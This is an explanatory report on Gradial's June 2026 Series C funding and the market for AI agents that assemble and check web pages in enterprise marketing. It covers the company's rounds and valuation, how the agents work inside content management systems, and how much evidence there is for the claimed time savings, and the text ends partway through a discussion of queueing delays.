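# Gradial's $65 million Series C and the market for AI agents in enterprise marketing

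## What did Gradial raise, from whom, and what does it sell?

Gradial is a Seattle software company that sells AI agents to the marketing departments of large companies. An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using other programs. For example, an agent asked for a product page can open the company's web publishing program, choose a template, fill it in, attach the pictures and send the draft to a reviewer, while a chatbot would only reply with text. Four Dartmouth College graduates founded Gradial in 2023, shortly after ChatGPT came out. In June 2026, it raised $65 million from venture capital investors. Axios' *Gradial raises $65M for agentic marketing* put the company's value at $675 million.

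### The product and its buyers

The publishing program in that example is a content management system (CMS), which a company uses to build, store and publish its web pages. Large companies use systems such as Adobe Experience Manager and Sitecore. When Gradial announced its first funding in February 2024, it described such systems as bulky and hard to maintain, with routine updates that require experienced users and involve several people. Gradial has an obvious interest in describing them this way, but the description helps explain its choice of product. Language models had just made marketing copy easy to write but had done little to shorten the wait to publish it.

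The content supply chain is the whole process of turning a marketing brief into published content. Gradial listed the people involved when it announced a later funding round in December 2025. A project manager takes in the request and routes it. A designer lays out the page in Figma, a design program, and a developer builds any missing components. Somebody writes the copy, somebody else finds or makes the images, a content author assembles the page in the CMS, and reviewers check it for accessibility and against the brand's rules. Further approvals follow, some of them at outside agencies. Gradial paraphrases marketers as saying that one new page takes more than ten people and over two weeks. Gradial (2026) says that updating a single page at a Fortune 500 company (one of the 500 largest in the United States by revenue) takes three to four days. Gradial provides no data to support either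 claim.

Gradial's agents take over many of those steps inside the programs that the customer already owns. They author pages, tag images, assemble content, check drafts for accessibility and brand compliance, and send them through the customer's existing approval chain. Axios lists Adobe, Salesforce, ServiceNow and Databricks among the systems they work across, and GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, adds Sitecore. The agents also look for cases where AI assistants such as ChatGPT leave the customer's brand out of an answer, then draft changes to the customer's content. Gradial also offers what it calls agentic content infrastructure, a cloud store for the brand rules, content, images and process knowledge that the agents need. The buyers are large companies, and the June announcement names Amazon Web Services (AWS), Prudential, T-Mobile, Vanguard, Kaiser Permanente and US Bank. They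 are paying mostly for speed, and a T-Mobile director credits Gradial with cutting the time to execute a campaign by 80 to 90 percent.

Adobe, Salesforce and most other software companies are adding agents to their own products. Gradial's chief executive, Doug Tallmadge, argues that a marketing department would do better with "an agent that spans across your workflow" than with a separate one at each step. This commercial case for Gradial depends on customers continuing to use many programs that connect badly.

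Press reports differ on how much work Gradial's agents leave to people. SiliconANGLE's *Agentic marketing AI startup Gradial grabs $65M in fresh funding* (2026) says the agents fix a brand's absence from AI answers, obtain approval and publish "without any human involvement". Axios says the agents route their drafts through existing approval processes, and The Next Web's *Gradial raises $65M to be the ‘AI glue’ for enterprise marketing* (2026) claims only that no human has to queue up a ticket with an agency. These two narrower accounts agree better with Gradial's announcement, which says the agents operate within the customer's guidelines and approvals. SiliconANGLE's description of the fix is also imprecise, because Gradial can edit only the pages that ChatGPT may draw on, not ChatGPT's answers.

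Four of the six customers named in the June announcement are an insurer, an asset manager, a health system and a bank. That fits Axios' report that some of the earliest adopters came from highly regulated industries. *Gradial Lands $65M Series C for Agentic Marketing Platform* (Nicastro, 2026) says Gradial focuses particularly on retail and e-commerce, which seems inconsistent with the named customers.

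Several of those companies have more than one tie to Gradial, which matters when they serve as references. AWS is a customer, and GeekWire reported that its chief executive, Matt Garman, featured Gradial in a keynote at the AWS conference in December 2025. Amazon also supplies some of the language models the agents run on, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Harnessing Agentic Marketing for the Enterprise*, a post by Madrona, the venture capital firm that first backed Gradial. A sponsor listing for a conference run by Braze, a marketing software company, also names Microsoft, GM and GSK as customers, and Microsoft has since accepted Gradial into one of its startup programs. A March press release (Gradial, 2025) lists customers and partners together, with AWS and Adobe next to consultancies such as Slalom and EPAM Systems, without showing which companies paid for the product and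 which helped sell it.

### The Series C

Gradial announced its $65 million Series C on 17 June 2026. Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies over a series of rounds, usually starting with a seed round and followed by Series A, B and C. By Series C, a company normally has paying customers and wants money to grow faster. Insight Partners led Gradial's round. A lead investor negotiates the terms and usually invests the most. Three existing shareholders, VMG Partners, Madrona and PruVen Capital, also invested. How much each of the four firms invested is not public. Axios reports that Gradial intends to spend the money on hiring in engineering, sales and marketing.

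Teddie Wardi, a managing director at Insight, joined Gradial's board with the deal. Sunny Gupta had joined shortly before. According to Smartsheet's *Sunny Gupta*, he co-founded Apptio, a software company that IBM bought for $4.6 billion in 2023, and is now executive chair of Smartsheet, which makes work management software. These people know one another from earlier deals. Madrona invested in both Apptio and Smartsheet, and worked with Insight on Smartsheet. In its post on the Series C, Madrona predicts that Gradial may outdo Smartsheet, which it says has more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Madrona owns part of Gradial, so it gains if later investors believe this prediction.

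The $675 million valuation could be pre-money, meaning what investors agree the company is worth before their cash arrives, or post-money, which includes the cash. Axios does not specify which, Gradial's announcement gives no valuation, and the outlets that repeated the number on 18 June took it from Axios. If the figure is post-money, Gradial was worth $610 million before the deal and the new money bought 65/675 of the company, or 9.6 percent. If it is pre-money, the company was worth $740 million after the deal and the same cash bought 8.8 percent. Reports of venture rounds more often quote the post-money figure, so the $675 million is probably post-money.

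The difference also affects the calculation of how fast the price rose. GeekWire reported a valuation of $350 million at the Series B in December 2025, and $675 million is 1.93 times that. But part of the increase is the $65 million that investors paid in. If both figures are post-money, and Gradial issued no other shares between the rounds, the value of an existing share rose 74 percent in about six months, in line with the company's rise from $350 million after the Series B to $610 million just before the Series C.

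Each number is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares, old and new, rather than a market price like a listed company's. Venture investors commonly buy preferred shares, which are repaid before the founders' and employees' ordinary shares if the company sells for little, so this method tends to overstate the value of older shares with weaker rights. Gradial has not published the terms.

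Investors in subscription software usually compare such a price with annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscription contracts a company holds. A customer who signs a one-year contract for $600,000 on 1 June adds $600,000 to ARR that day, but the company has earned only $50,000 of that as revenue by the end of the month. Gradial reports that its ARR grew more than tenfold in the twelve months before the deal, but gives neither the starting nor the final figure.

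The round was large for the Seattle area but not exceptional. Startups there raised $2.7 billion in 163 deals in the first half of 2026, about 40 percent less than a year earlier, according to PitchBook-NVCA data reported by GeekWire. Gradial's $65 million was nearly four times the average deal of about $17 million, but in the second quarter alone the fusion company Helion Energy raised $465 million and the security company XBOW raised $155 million. Nationally, investors were shifting money toward older startups and later rounds like Gradial's. *The venture market shifted in the first half of the year* (Neville, 2026) reports $58.7 billion in venture funding recorded by Carta, a company that keeps startups' share registers, of which $31.8 billion went to rounds at Series C or later. Seed funding fell by almost half, to $3.8 billion.

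### Four rounds and three totals

Gradial says it has raised "over $110M in the past 16 months", while Axios reports a total of more than $120 million. The individual rounds explain the difference.

| Round | Announced | Amount | Lead investor | Other investors named | Reported valuation | Staff at the time | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | February 2024 | $5.4 million | Madrona | General Advance, Outsiders Fund, Space Capital | None | 7 | $5.4 million |
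| Series A | 17 March 2025 | $13 million | Madrona | PruVen Capital, General Advance, Outsiders Fund, DLA Piper | None | 20 | $18.4 million |
| Series B | December 2025 | $35 million | VMG Partners | Madrona, PruVen Capital | $350 million | About 50 | $53.4 million |
| Series C | 17 June 2026 | $65 million | Insight Partners | VMG Partners, Madrona, PruVen Capital | $675 million | About 100 | $118.4 million |

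The last three rounds total $113 million and all fall within the sixteen months before the announcement, so Gradial's phrase is accurate. Adding the seed round, which is older and so not included, brings the total to $118.4 million, slightly less than Axios' figure.

The shortfall goes back to the Series A. Gradial's press release of March 2025 put total funding at "nearly $20 million", although the two rounds announced by then totaled $18.4 million. Nine months later the company raised another $35 million and reported a total of $55 million. Its law firm, DLA Piper, which had also bought shares in the Series A, repeated that figure in a notice on the deal (DLA Piper, 2025). The $65 million raised in June 2026 brings the reported total to $120 million. Rounding would explain the shortfall, which is at most about $2 million, and so would a small unannounced investment. Madrona's *Gradial's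 Series A* provides slight evidence of such an investment, since it refers to an earlier "pre-seed" investment, while Madrona's other posts mention only a seed round.

Trade press coverage of the funding rounds contains two slips. GeekWire's report on the Series B dates the Series A to May 2025, but the press release and an earlier GeekWire story date it to March. Nicastro writes that the Series B was "also led by VMG Partners", which implies that VMG led the Series C too. The same article correctly names Insight as the leader of the Series C, and Madrona's *Making AI Agents Work* confirms that VMG led only the Series B.

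### Founders and staff

The company's legal name is Panorama Artificial Intelligence Corp., according to SiliconANGLE, and it first did business as Pano AI. Tallmadge managed software engineers at SpaceX, where he worked on the Starlink satellite internet service. Deip Kumar, the chief technology officer, also came from Starlink and had worked at Microsoft. Anish Chadalavada, the chief growth officer, worked on AI strategy at Microsoft and invested in technology companies for Point72 Ventures. Anup Chamrajnagar, the chief operating officer, also came from Point72. Chadalavada and Chamrajnagar came from strategy or investment, although The Next Web calls all four former SpaceX and Microsoft engineers.

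The number of founders varies by document. The seed announcement of February 2024 lists three, with Chadalavada as chief operating officer, and omits Chamrajnagar. By March 2025, Chamrajnagar was chief operating officer and appeared as the fourth founder. Madrona's post on the Series C also lists a "Vikas" among the co-founders. This is Vikas Kamran, an early adviser whom Gradial (2025) announced as its new president in August of that year. Richard Rocca joined at the same time to run sales, after more than a decade at Adobe managing some of its largest accounts. His experience suited Gradial because its agents work inside Adobe's programs.

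Gradial has described itself differently in nearly every funding round. Its seed announcement used the terms "marketing copilot" and "modern content management system", and GeekWire reported at the time that the company also had a tool that let sales teams query their customer records. A year later Gradial was describing agents for the content supply chain, then an "agentic marketing platform", and by June 2026 a "system of work". The work its software does has changed less. It has included updating pages in large companies' CMSs since the first announcement, and according to Madrona's account of the Series C, Gradial started with big corporate websites and is only now extending to email, AI search and whole campaigns.

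In November 2025, just before its Series B, Gradial formed a partnership with Stagwell, an advertising group, which gave it another way to reach large clients. Since the Series C, the company has mostly announced hires, partners and features. It joined Microsoft's Pegasus Program for startups on 29 July 2026. On 10 September it named Lynn Girotto chief marketing officer, according to Gradial's *Ideas from where the work gets done*. Girotto had held the same post at Heap, Vimeo and Qualtrics. Later that month, Gradial released test versions of a tool called Workflow Composer and a connection to Commerce Cloud, Salesforce's software for online shops.

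## How do the agents turn a request into a published page?

Suppose a bank raises the interest rate on a savings account and wants to update its web page. The headline shows the old rate, the photograph is from a campaign that has ended, and the small print needs new wording. Making these changes takes a few minutes, but publishing them can take days because the request passes through several people and programs.

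### A page update by hand

The account's product manager opens a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work requests. The ticket waits in a queue until somebody on the web team picks it up. A copywriter supplies the headline and the small print. A web producer then opens the CMS, finds the page and looks for the components to change. Components are ready-made page elements such as banners, buttons and text blocks, each with fields to fill in.

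The new photograph comes from the company's library of images and video, called a digital asset management system (DAM). Someone has to tag it there with details such as its product, campaign and license expiry date so that colleagues can easily find it again. The producer adds a text description for people who use screen readers, and a colleague checks the page against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the standard for making web pages usable by people with disabilities. A lawyer compares the small print with the terms of the account. Once the page's owner approves the page, the producer publishes it and closes the ticket. If a reviewer finds a fault, the page goes back to the producer and some of the checks start again.

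AWS's *How Gradial built the first agentic AI platform*, a customer case study, gives the same three to four days for a simple update as Gradial's June announcement, and four to six weeks for a new page. It also says a large seasonal campaign can take up to 1,700 hours of coordination. These figures probably came from Gradial, because AWS buys Gradial's software and sells Gradial cloud computing, and the case study quotes only Gradial's chief operating officer, Anup Chamrajnagar. Gradial (2025) gave the same durations in a post about the AWS conference, along with "up to 20 distinct steps" for a new page. Anthropic's *Gradial scales enterprise marketing execution with Claude Opus 4.7*, a customer story from another supplier, gives more than 20 steps between a brief and a live campaign. All three companies have a commercial interest in these estimates, and none has published a list of the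 steps or the number of businesses behind the averages.

A marketer in AWS's own marketing department spent up to four hours configuring a page in the CMS, according to AWS's *From hours to minutes* (2026). The request first went through a kickoff call and a wait in the backlog, and the page then went through copy and design reviews, link tests, technical validation and sign-off. Sometimes an image failed the accessibility check after hours of assembly, which meant another round of review. AWS's marketing chief, Julia White, told The Current, an advertising news site, that the department makes around 10,000 new pages a year.

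Hands-on work takes up a small part of the time between a request and a published page. If a page takes four weeks, or about 160 working hours, and only four of those hours go to assembly, software that assembled the page instantly would cut the total by 2.5 percent. Larger reductions have to come from shortening queues or catching faults before a reviewer does, and Gradial's system is designed to do both.

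### The same update through Gradial

Gradial calls its product a harness, meaning the software around a language model. According to Anthropic, Gradial's harness consists of an orchestration engine that divides up the work, a knowledge graph that holds each customer's brand and workflow context, connectors to marketing programs, and layers that check every output. Even the savings page would use all four parts.

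The product manager assigns the Jira ticket to Gradial instead of a web producer. Requests can also arrive through other ticketing programs, Slack or Gradial's own interface. The newest connection in Gradial's release notes is to Smartsheet, whose executive chair, Sunny Gupta, sits on Gradial's board. In Smartsheet, the software checks for new rows every five minutes, compares each request with the team's rules and comments if something is missing.

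Gradial says the most common cause of unexpected output is an underspecified task description, and it asks users for a clear goal, the exact change and one concrete example. For the bank, that means giving the page's address, the new rate and the approved wording, rather than just asking the agents to "update the savings page".

The orchestration engine then splits the ticket into subtasks. For the savings page, these might be finding the page, replacing the headline, fetching a photograph, changing the small print and checking the result. Gradial's 2025 post describes an agent that chooses among specialist agents for writing content, converting designs, working in a particular CMS and checking quality. The engine must also put the subtasks in the right order. The headline and photograph can be handled at the same time, but the final check must wait for both. In Gradial's own example, the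 software builds the main campaign page from a design, fetches the images, creates versions for three regional markets and then checks all four pages.

Before editing the page, the agent takes the photograph from the DAM and looks up the rules that apply. A knowledge graph suits such rules because it records items and the links between them. Gradial has not published the structure of its graph, but it could link savings pages to the disclaimer they need, and the disclaimer to the lawyer who approves changes to it. According to Anthropic, when a new customer joins, Claude reads the customer's brand guidelines, design documents and component libraries and extracts structured rules from them.

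The agent then drafts the change. Gradial's *Change Copy, Links or Images on a Page* limits the edit to a component the user has selected, so the agent is less likely to alter anything else on the page. The user can correct the draft before it reaches the CMS. Automated checks look for problems such as empty required fields, a faulty heading structure or text too long for its slot. In Adobe Experience Manager, Gradial can then apply the edit to a "Launch", an isolated copy of the page. The public page doesn't change until someone publishes the copy.

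Sitecore says Gradial's agents create and update pages in its CMS through programming interfaces, which accept structured commands from other software. Gradial says its agents navigate a customer's programs the way a skilled team member would, which suggests that they click through screens. Programming interfaces are usually more dependable than clicking, because moving a button on the screen does not break the connection. They also suit large companies' security rules. The agents work through their own account, and Gradial says the customer should restrict it to the parts of the site where the agents are expected to work.

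Finally, a reviewer looks at the staged page, and Gradial updates the Jira ticket and records what happened. According to Gradial's *Content Updates*, the agents do not write to the live site by default, though a customer can enable publishing. Gradial says the cycle takes minutes for a standard update. That must mean only the software's share of the work, because the page still has to wait for a lawyer if the bank wants one to read the small print.

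The savings are easier to believe for repetitive changes. If the bank renamed the account, someone would have to find and edit every page that uses the old name. Gradial's site search looks through stored page snapshots, creates a separate task for each match, edits each page on its own isolated copy and reports the results individually. Several hundred small edits can run at once. A mistaken instruction can affect just as many pages, so the isolated copies matter more here than for a single headline.

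### Building a new page

The savings page already had a layout, but for a new page an agent has to choose components and fit them together. Some large companies have hundreds of component types, with rules that vary between business units.

Gradial's agents learn these components from model pages that the customer prepares. For each kind of page, such as a product page or an article, Gradial's *Golden Pages* tells the customer to build one complete example in its own CMS, with every pattern the agents may use. A pattern is a group of components that belong together, such as a title, an image and a button that form a banner. The customer places them in one container so that the software stores them as a unit. The agents cannot use a pattern that is missing from the example. To test each pattern, Gradial suggests copying it to another page of the same kind and checking that it displays properly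 without repairs.

The software then records each pattern's structure and classifies its fields as editable or fixed. Headlines, body text and image locations are normally editable, while component types and layout identifiers stay fixed. This automatic classification is sometimes wrong. The agent leaves the old text in place if a headline is marked as fixed, and may damage the layout if a layout identifier is marked as editable. Customers can correct the classification, but Gradial advises them to contact support if they are unsure. Each pattern also belongs to one environment, so a customer that tests patterns on a staging site has to import them again for the live site.

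With the patterns in place, the user can start a page from a similar existing page, the patterns themselves, a written brief or a Figma design. Copying a similar page is the fastest and most common method, according to Gradial's *New Page Workflow*, because the components are already in the right places. With a brief or a design, the agent first produces a plan, which Gradial calls a digital copy doc, showing which component will hold each piece of text and where the images will go. A person reviews the plan, edits it if necessary and tells the agent to build the page in the CMS.

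Figma designs are the hardest starting point. The agent compares the look of each part of the design with its stored patterns and picks the closest match. But two components can look alike and behave differently, and a designer may draw something for which no component exists. Gradial says that human review of the matches is critical and that the process often takes several attempts. Gradial's *Turn approved briefs and designs into governed CMS drafts* says the software will refer unclear cases to a reviewer instead of inventing a component. A design that needs a new component still has to wait for a developer to build it.

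Gradial estimates that a new customer will need six to twelve weeks to put the agents into full use. To prepare, the customer has to supply an engineer or systems architect, connect its programs, prepare the example pages, write its quality rules and train its staff. The longest phase is usually waiting for the customer's IT department to complete a security review and issue the necessary accounts.

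### The system at AWS Marketing

AWS has published the most detailed account of Gradial at work in one company. A technology team in AWS's marketing department worked with Gradial to build a system that assembles web pages, the step that took the most time. Seven people, two of them Gradial employees, wrote AWS's April 2026 post about the system. Gradial's *From Hours to Minutes* (2026), published twelve days later, describes the same design and results, so it adds no independent confirmation.

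A marketer describes the page in ordinary language. Gradial passes the description to models on Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers language models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude and Amazon's Nova. The models identify which components the page needs. For instance, a page about a new database service might need a banner, three feature cards, a customer quotation and a sign-up button. Gradial's agents then arrange the layout, select the exact components and fill in their settings. Previously, a marketer needed to know the CMS well to do this.

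While the agents assemble the page, the system checks it through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP is an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Here the tools are AWS's own content-checking services, which compare the page with AWS's internal compliance and quality guidelines and its standards for search engines, accessibility and branding. If an image has no text description, the author can add one in the same session.

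AWS therefore keeps control of the tests, and Gradial runs them early. In the old process, reviewers found most faults after the page was finished, when a single correction could set off another cycle of review. Gradial's general documentation puts the checks between the agent's work and the human review, while the AWS design runs them during assembly. Fewer faulty pages should therefore reach reviewers, although AWS has not published how often the checks find faults or how many pages reviewers still send back.

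The last part is a proxy layer, a program that sits between Gradial and the CMS. Gradial sends it structured instructions, such as which template to use and which text goes in each component. The proxy passes them to the CMS, which creates the page and applies its usual publishing rules. This lets AWS add agents without replacing the system that serves its website. A proxy can also block commands that the agents should not give, but AWS has not described any such restrictions.

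AWS reports that assembling a page now takes about ten minutes. That figure excludes the kickoff call, time spent in the backlog and stakeholder sign-off. AWS has not named the CMS or explained how the system divides its work between Claude and Nova.

### Why Gradial uses several models

Different subtasks in building a page suit different models. Chamrajnagar and Raman write in *Powering Enterprise Content Ops with Gradial and Amazon Nova* that a typical new page requires hundreds of records in the CMS, which the software has to sort into categories under the brand's rules. Each record is a small job, so a cheap, fast model can handle it, and a small difference in price adds up over hundreds of calls. Checking a bank's disclaimer takes far fewer calls, and a mistake there could mislead customers, so a more expensive model is easier to justify.

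The AWS case study describes a rough division of work in which Nova models handle basic authoring, such as turning a Jira ticket into an update in Adobe Experience Manager, while Claude handles quality checks, compliance and optimization. Nova Pro also reads the images in Gradial's Figma process, where Chamrajnagar and Raman say it was faster and cheaper than alternatives of similar quality. Another Amazon model, Nova Act, operates a web browser. Gradial uses it to imitate visitors looking for something, such as a price, and to count the clicks they need.

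Anthropic describes a larger role for Claude than Amazon does in its case study. In Anthropic's account, which is probably the later of the two, Claude checks pages against brand rules and WCAG, and also writes content into CMS components when the instructions are detailed. Both accounts could be accurate if Nova does the routine authoring and Claude does the more difficult work. Gradial may also have moved work to Claude as newer versions came out. Amazon and Anthropic each have an interest in making their own model look important, and neither reports what share of the tasks its model performs.

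The benefit of this division is hard to measure from outside. AWS says that Nova gave Gradial "35% optimization" and up to 50 percent more efficiency than other models, but it doesn't say whether either percentage measures cost, time or something else. The practical advantages are clearer. Gradial can replace a model when a better one appears, and it can run Claude through Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud, which helps with customers whose compliance rules limit where they may process data.

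### The test on 25 tasks

To send each subtask to the right model, Gradial has to know what each model is good at. Anthropic describes one evaluation that used 25 real content tasks from customers' campaigns. They ranged in difficulty from adding a compliance disclosure on a page to creating complete web pages and emails with several sections and tables.

All the leading models reproduced the content almost perfectly, but they differed in where they put it. A web page is a set of containers inside other containers. A section of the savings page might have two columns, with a list in the right-hand column made up of cards that each describe one account. If an agent adds a new card to the section instead of the list, the text is correct, but the card may stretch across the whole page or appear below the columns. A test that only compared the text would miss the error. Doug Tallmadge, Gradial's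 chief executive, says Claude Opus often handled such placements better because it took more account of the page's existing structure.

This result is plausible, and Gradial has a reason to judge models carefully, since its customers see the mistakes. But neither company has published the scores, the names of the other models, the number of tasks at each level of difficulty or the grading method. The sample is also small, at 25 tasks. If two equally capable models tied on 22 of them, one or the other would win all three remaining tasks a quarter of the time. "Often" better could therefore reflect a real difference or chance.

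Tallmadge says Claude's long context is another advantage. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Anthropic gives Claude's as one million tokens, which is several hundred thousand English words. A job may come with a long brand guide, a full description of the page's components and detailed authoring instructions. If these don't fit, the software has to summarize them or feed them to the model in pieces, and either method can lose a condition. For example, a bank's guide might require one disclaimer on every savings page and a different one for accounts with an introductory rate. If the summary left out the exception, the agent would put the wrong disclaimer on the pages for those accounts.

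Gradial tells customers to select only the patterns a page needs, because this produces better results than loading the whole library. A long context window therefore helps keep the relevant rules complete, but a person or another part of the software still has to leave out the irrelevant ones.

### Skills, memory and the September 2026 release

Gradial has been adding ways to choose which instructions and past decisions the agents receive. Customers can write "skills", reusable sets of instructions for a process, a brand rule or a compliance requirement, and the software selects the ones that suit each task. Skills grew out of an earlier feature called rules, which mostly listed things for agents to avoid. Gradial's assistant, Grady, can also draft and revise skills from completed work. An optional memory feature summarizes earlier jobs so that later ones can reuse their decisions. It links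 each reused item to the conversation it came from, so users can check whether an old decision still applies.

A single skill can affect many pages, so a careless edit to a skill may do more harm than a mistake on one page. Gradial's release of 28 September 2026 included a Skills Diff Viewer, which shows the differences between two versions of a skill. According to Gradial, the comparison covers the skill's text, its owner, whether it is switched on and where it applies. If the agents start using the wrong disclaimer, an administrator can look for a recent change to the skill that might explain it.

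The same release introduced a redesigned Task Workspace for jobs with many parts. It displays subtasks as a diagram, a table, a board or a calendar, and shows which ones are waiting for others to finish. It suits whole campaigns, where people need to supervise dozens of jobs without opening each one. Gradial made it available to all customers later in the autumn.

### Agentic content infrastructure

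An agent with better instructions can still fail if the information it needs is scattered. The bank may keep its pages in a CMS, its photographs in three libraries, its brand guidelines in an old PDF and its current interest rate in a ticket. *Agentic Content Infrastructure*, a white paper Gradial published in May 2026, argues that such gaps cause more failures than weak reasoning does. Even a more capable model cannot retrieve a document it has no access to, and it may pick the wrong logo if it finds two versions.

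To fix this, Gradial keeps the material in its cloud store, agentic content infrastructure (ACI), where agents can read and change it. According to the white paper, people set the direction, specialized agents do the work, and ACI holds the context, built on ordinary cloud storage from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The context includes the brand's rules, images and pages, as well as legal policies, customer segments and current offers. Each item is structured data with a version history, so software can look up the current value without interpreting a document.

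A page in this system is a JSON file, a text file that stores data in named fields. It combines a small set of approved blocks, such as containers and grids, and the system checks the file against a schema, which defines what a page may contain. If the brand's list contains eight colors, an agent cannot publish a page that uses a ninth. The savings page could also refer to one stored interest rate instead of containing its own copy, so that changing the rate once would update every page that refers to it.

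Gradial says this builds compliance into the system instead of relying on reviewers to enforce it. That is true of rules that software can test exactly, such as a schema requirement that every savings page have a disclaimer. But a schema can't detect a misleading disclaimer or an incorrect rate, and an incorrect rate in a central store would appear on every page that uses it.

ACI is already a product, but customers have to request access. Gradial describes it as a foundation for content-driven websites, with a history of every change and separate branches for unfinished work. Programmers have long managed code this way. According to Gradial's *Why ACI*, content teams decide which approved changes go live, developers maintain the components and define valid content, and platform teams manage storage and hosting. Gradial's *Agent native design* requires agents' work to pass the same tests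 and reviews as work done by hand.

This is awkward for Gradial, because its main selling point has been that customers can keep the software they own. Gradial still tells them that it works as an overlay and does not build a separate content repository. But its instructions for creating pages now list ACI as a supported CMS, alongside Adobe Experience Manager and Sitecore. Gradial also predicts in the white paper that the CMS and the DAM will either become part of the new structure or disappear. These positions are compatible for now if ACI remains optional, but a customer that adopts ACI stores content in Gradial's system.

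The white paper's evidence that ACI already works is thin. Gradial presents AWS and T-Mobile as early adopters and cites the AWS case study, but that study describes agents working across existing CMSs, image libraries and ticketing programs. In an account published a month before the white paper, AWS says the proxy layer preserves the CMS's role as the publishing system. The white paper also cites the consultancy McKinsey's finding that about 90 percent of marketing chiefs are testing AI, while fewer than 10 percent have deployed it from end to end with measurable value. Gradial blames scattered context for the gap. Its setup guide suggests another cause, since the longest part of connecting a new customer is usually waiting for the IT department to issue passwords.

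## How good is the evidence for the time savings?

Gradial, its customers and its suppliers report that the agents cut the time marketing jobs take by 80 to about 97 percent. Nobody has published a controlled comparison to support these figures, and they measure different things. Some measure hours of hands-on work, others measure the time to run a campaign, and one may only be a deadline that a team promises to meet.

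Most of the sources are also Gradial's customers or suppliers, which gives them a reason to favor it. AWS is both, and it helped build the page system whose results it reports. T-Mobile's results reached the public mostly through Gradial's marketing, including a customer story that Gradial (2026) posted in March.

| Result | Source | What it measures | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four hours cut to about ten minutes | AWS, with Gradial | Assembling one web page | The top of a range, with no average |
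| 80 to 90 percent less time | Axios, citing T-Mobile's Nick Pappas | Executing a campaign | Not given |
| 1,000 to 1,200 hours cut to about 80 | Gradial | All working hours on one T-Mobile campaign | A rough figure for the same campaign in the past |
| More than 300 hours cut to under 10 | Anthropic | Bulk updates of page components | No customer or number of components given |
| 90 percent faster | Anthropic | Campaign execution at one unnamed technology company | Not given |
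| "Up to 20x" | Gradial and AWS | "Efficiency", undefined | Not given |
| Ten days cut to the same day | Gradial | "SLA turnaround" | Ten days, at an unnamed customer |

Some of these figures may express the same result in different units. A team that needs 90 percent less time per job can do ten times as many jobs, which would explain the "10x more throughput" in the T-Mobile story. A 95 percent cut in time is a twentyfold speedup, so "up to 20x" could refer to AWS's page assembly. But the bulk updates improved more than thirtyfold, which exceeds "up to 20x" if both figures measure time.

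The ten-day figure is also hard to interpret because it refers to a service-level agreement (SLA), a commitment to finish requests within a set time, and teams may finish sooner. A team that promised ten days but usually delivered in three would save at most three days by moving to same-day work, although its SLA would improve by ten days.

### The T-Mobile figures

Axios attributes the 80 to 90 percent figure to Pappas, a senior director at T-Mobile. SiliconANGLE, which cites Axios for other parts of its story, says the claim comes from Gradial "rather than the wireless network operator itself". It doesn't explain why it attributes the claim to Gradial, and it doesn't mention Pappas.

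Gradial's own pages support Axios. The March story and the June announcement both quote Pappas, a T-Mobile manager, as saying that Gradial is achieving T-Mobile's goal of reducing time to market "by 80% plus". SiliconANGLE is right in a narrower sense, since the public evidence includes no report or data from T-Mobile itself.

The March story contains the only T-Mobile result measured in hours. A large campaign that used to take 1,000 to 1,200 hours of work over a month took about 80 hours in a pilot, a reduction of 92 to 93 percent, with people concentrating on quality assurance. Gradial says the agents' part took about 30 minutes, so people checking the output accounted for more than 99 percent of the remaining time, and faster agents could save at most another half hour.

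These are cumulative hours, so they don't show how soon the campaign went live. Ten people could do 80 hours of checking in a day, but the campaign would still take a month if the last approval took that long. Gradial also chose which campaign to publicize, and it doesn't say whether the 80 hours include connecting the software and preparing example pages. Its customer page now presents the pilot's hours as a quotation from Pappas. The page lists six other organizations, including GM, Cisco and Mayo Clinic, but gives no figures for them.

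### Ten thousand pages at AWS

AWS's page assembly is the best documented result, but accounts differ on how long a page took before automation. AWS says a marketer spent "up to four hours" on a page, while Gradial's account of the same project says one to four. AWS's marketing chief, Julia White, said four to four and a half hours in a July 2026 interview with The Current, *AWS CMO Julia White on using AI agents ‘to become more human’*. She said the time fell to about ten minutes "with the human reviewing".

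White was probably describing the Gradial system, because the times closely match that project's, but White did not name Gradial and estimated that the department had deployed thousands of agents. White's hours seem to cover more of the work, since they include testing links and publishing, while AWS's post lists link testing separately from the four hours of assembly.

AWS makes about 10,000 new pages a year, so the total time saved depends heavily on the baseline. If a page used to take one hour, the agents save 50 minutes per page, or about 8,300 hours a year. If it took four and a half hours, they save four hours and 20 minutes per page, or about 43,300 hours a year. At 1,800 working hours per person per year, that is the time of about five people in the first case and 24 in the second. Both calculations assume that the agents assemble every page and take ten minutes per page on average.

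AWS has not published the old average or the number of pages it timed. Its 95 percent figure compares the slowest old pages with a typical new one, which exaggerates the change. For a page that used to take an hour, ten minutes is a reduction of 83 percent. That would still be a large saving, and one that is plausible for a job that is mostly filling in fields.

### From faster assembly to faster publication

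Faster assembly hardly matters for a page that takes four weeks to publish, but it matters more when the rest of the process is short. Suppose a page takes only 32 working hours (four working days) from request to launch, with four hours spent on assembly and 28 on waiting, review and corrections. Cutting assembly to ten minutes would save three hours and 50 minutes, or 12 percent of the total.

To make the whole process 80 percent faster, AWS would have to cut it to 6.4 hours. Assembly would take ten minutes of that, so waiting and review would have to shrink by about 78 percent, to a little over six hours. Gradial's early checks could help. AWS says faults found late can add "hours or even days". If half of all pages used to fail a review and each failure added eight hours, catching every fault during assembly would save an average of four hours per page, slightly more than the faster assembly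 saves.

White said translation, which AWS has also handed partly to agents, used to take up to two weeks and now typically takes no more than a couple of days. Neither White nor AWS has given comparable elapsed times for web pages.

Faster drafts can even make the wait longer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team whose tasks line up for human attention. In a simplified version of their formula, tasks arrive at random at a rate of λ per hour, each needs T hours of attention, and the team can supply one hour of attention per hour. The average wait before anyone starts on a task is

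W = λ · E[T²] / (2 · (1 − λ · E[T])),

where E means the average. Because the formula squares T, a few very long jobs add a lot to everyone's wait.

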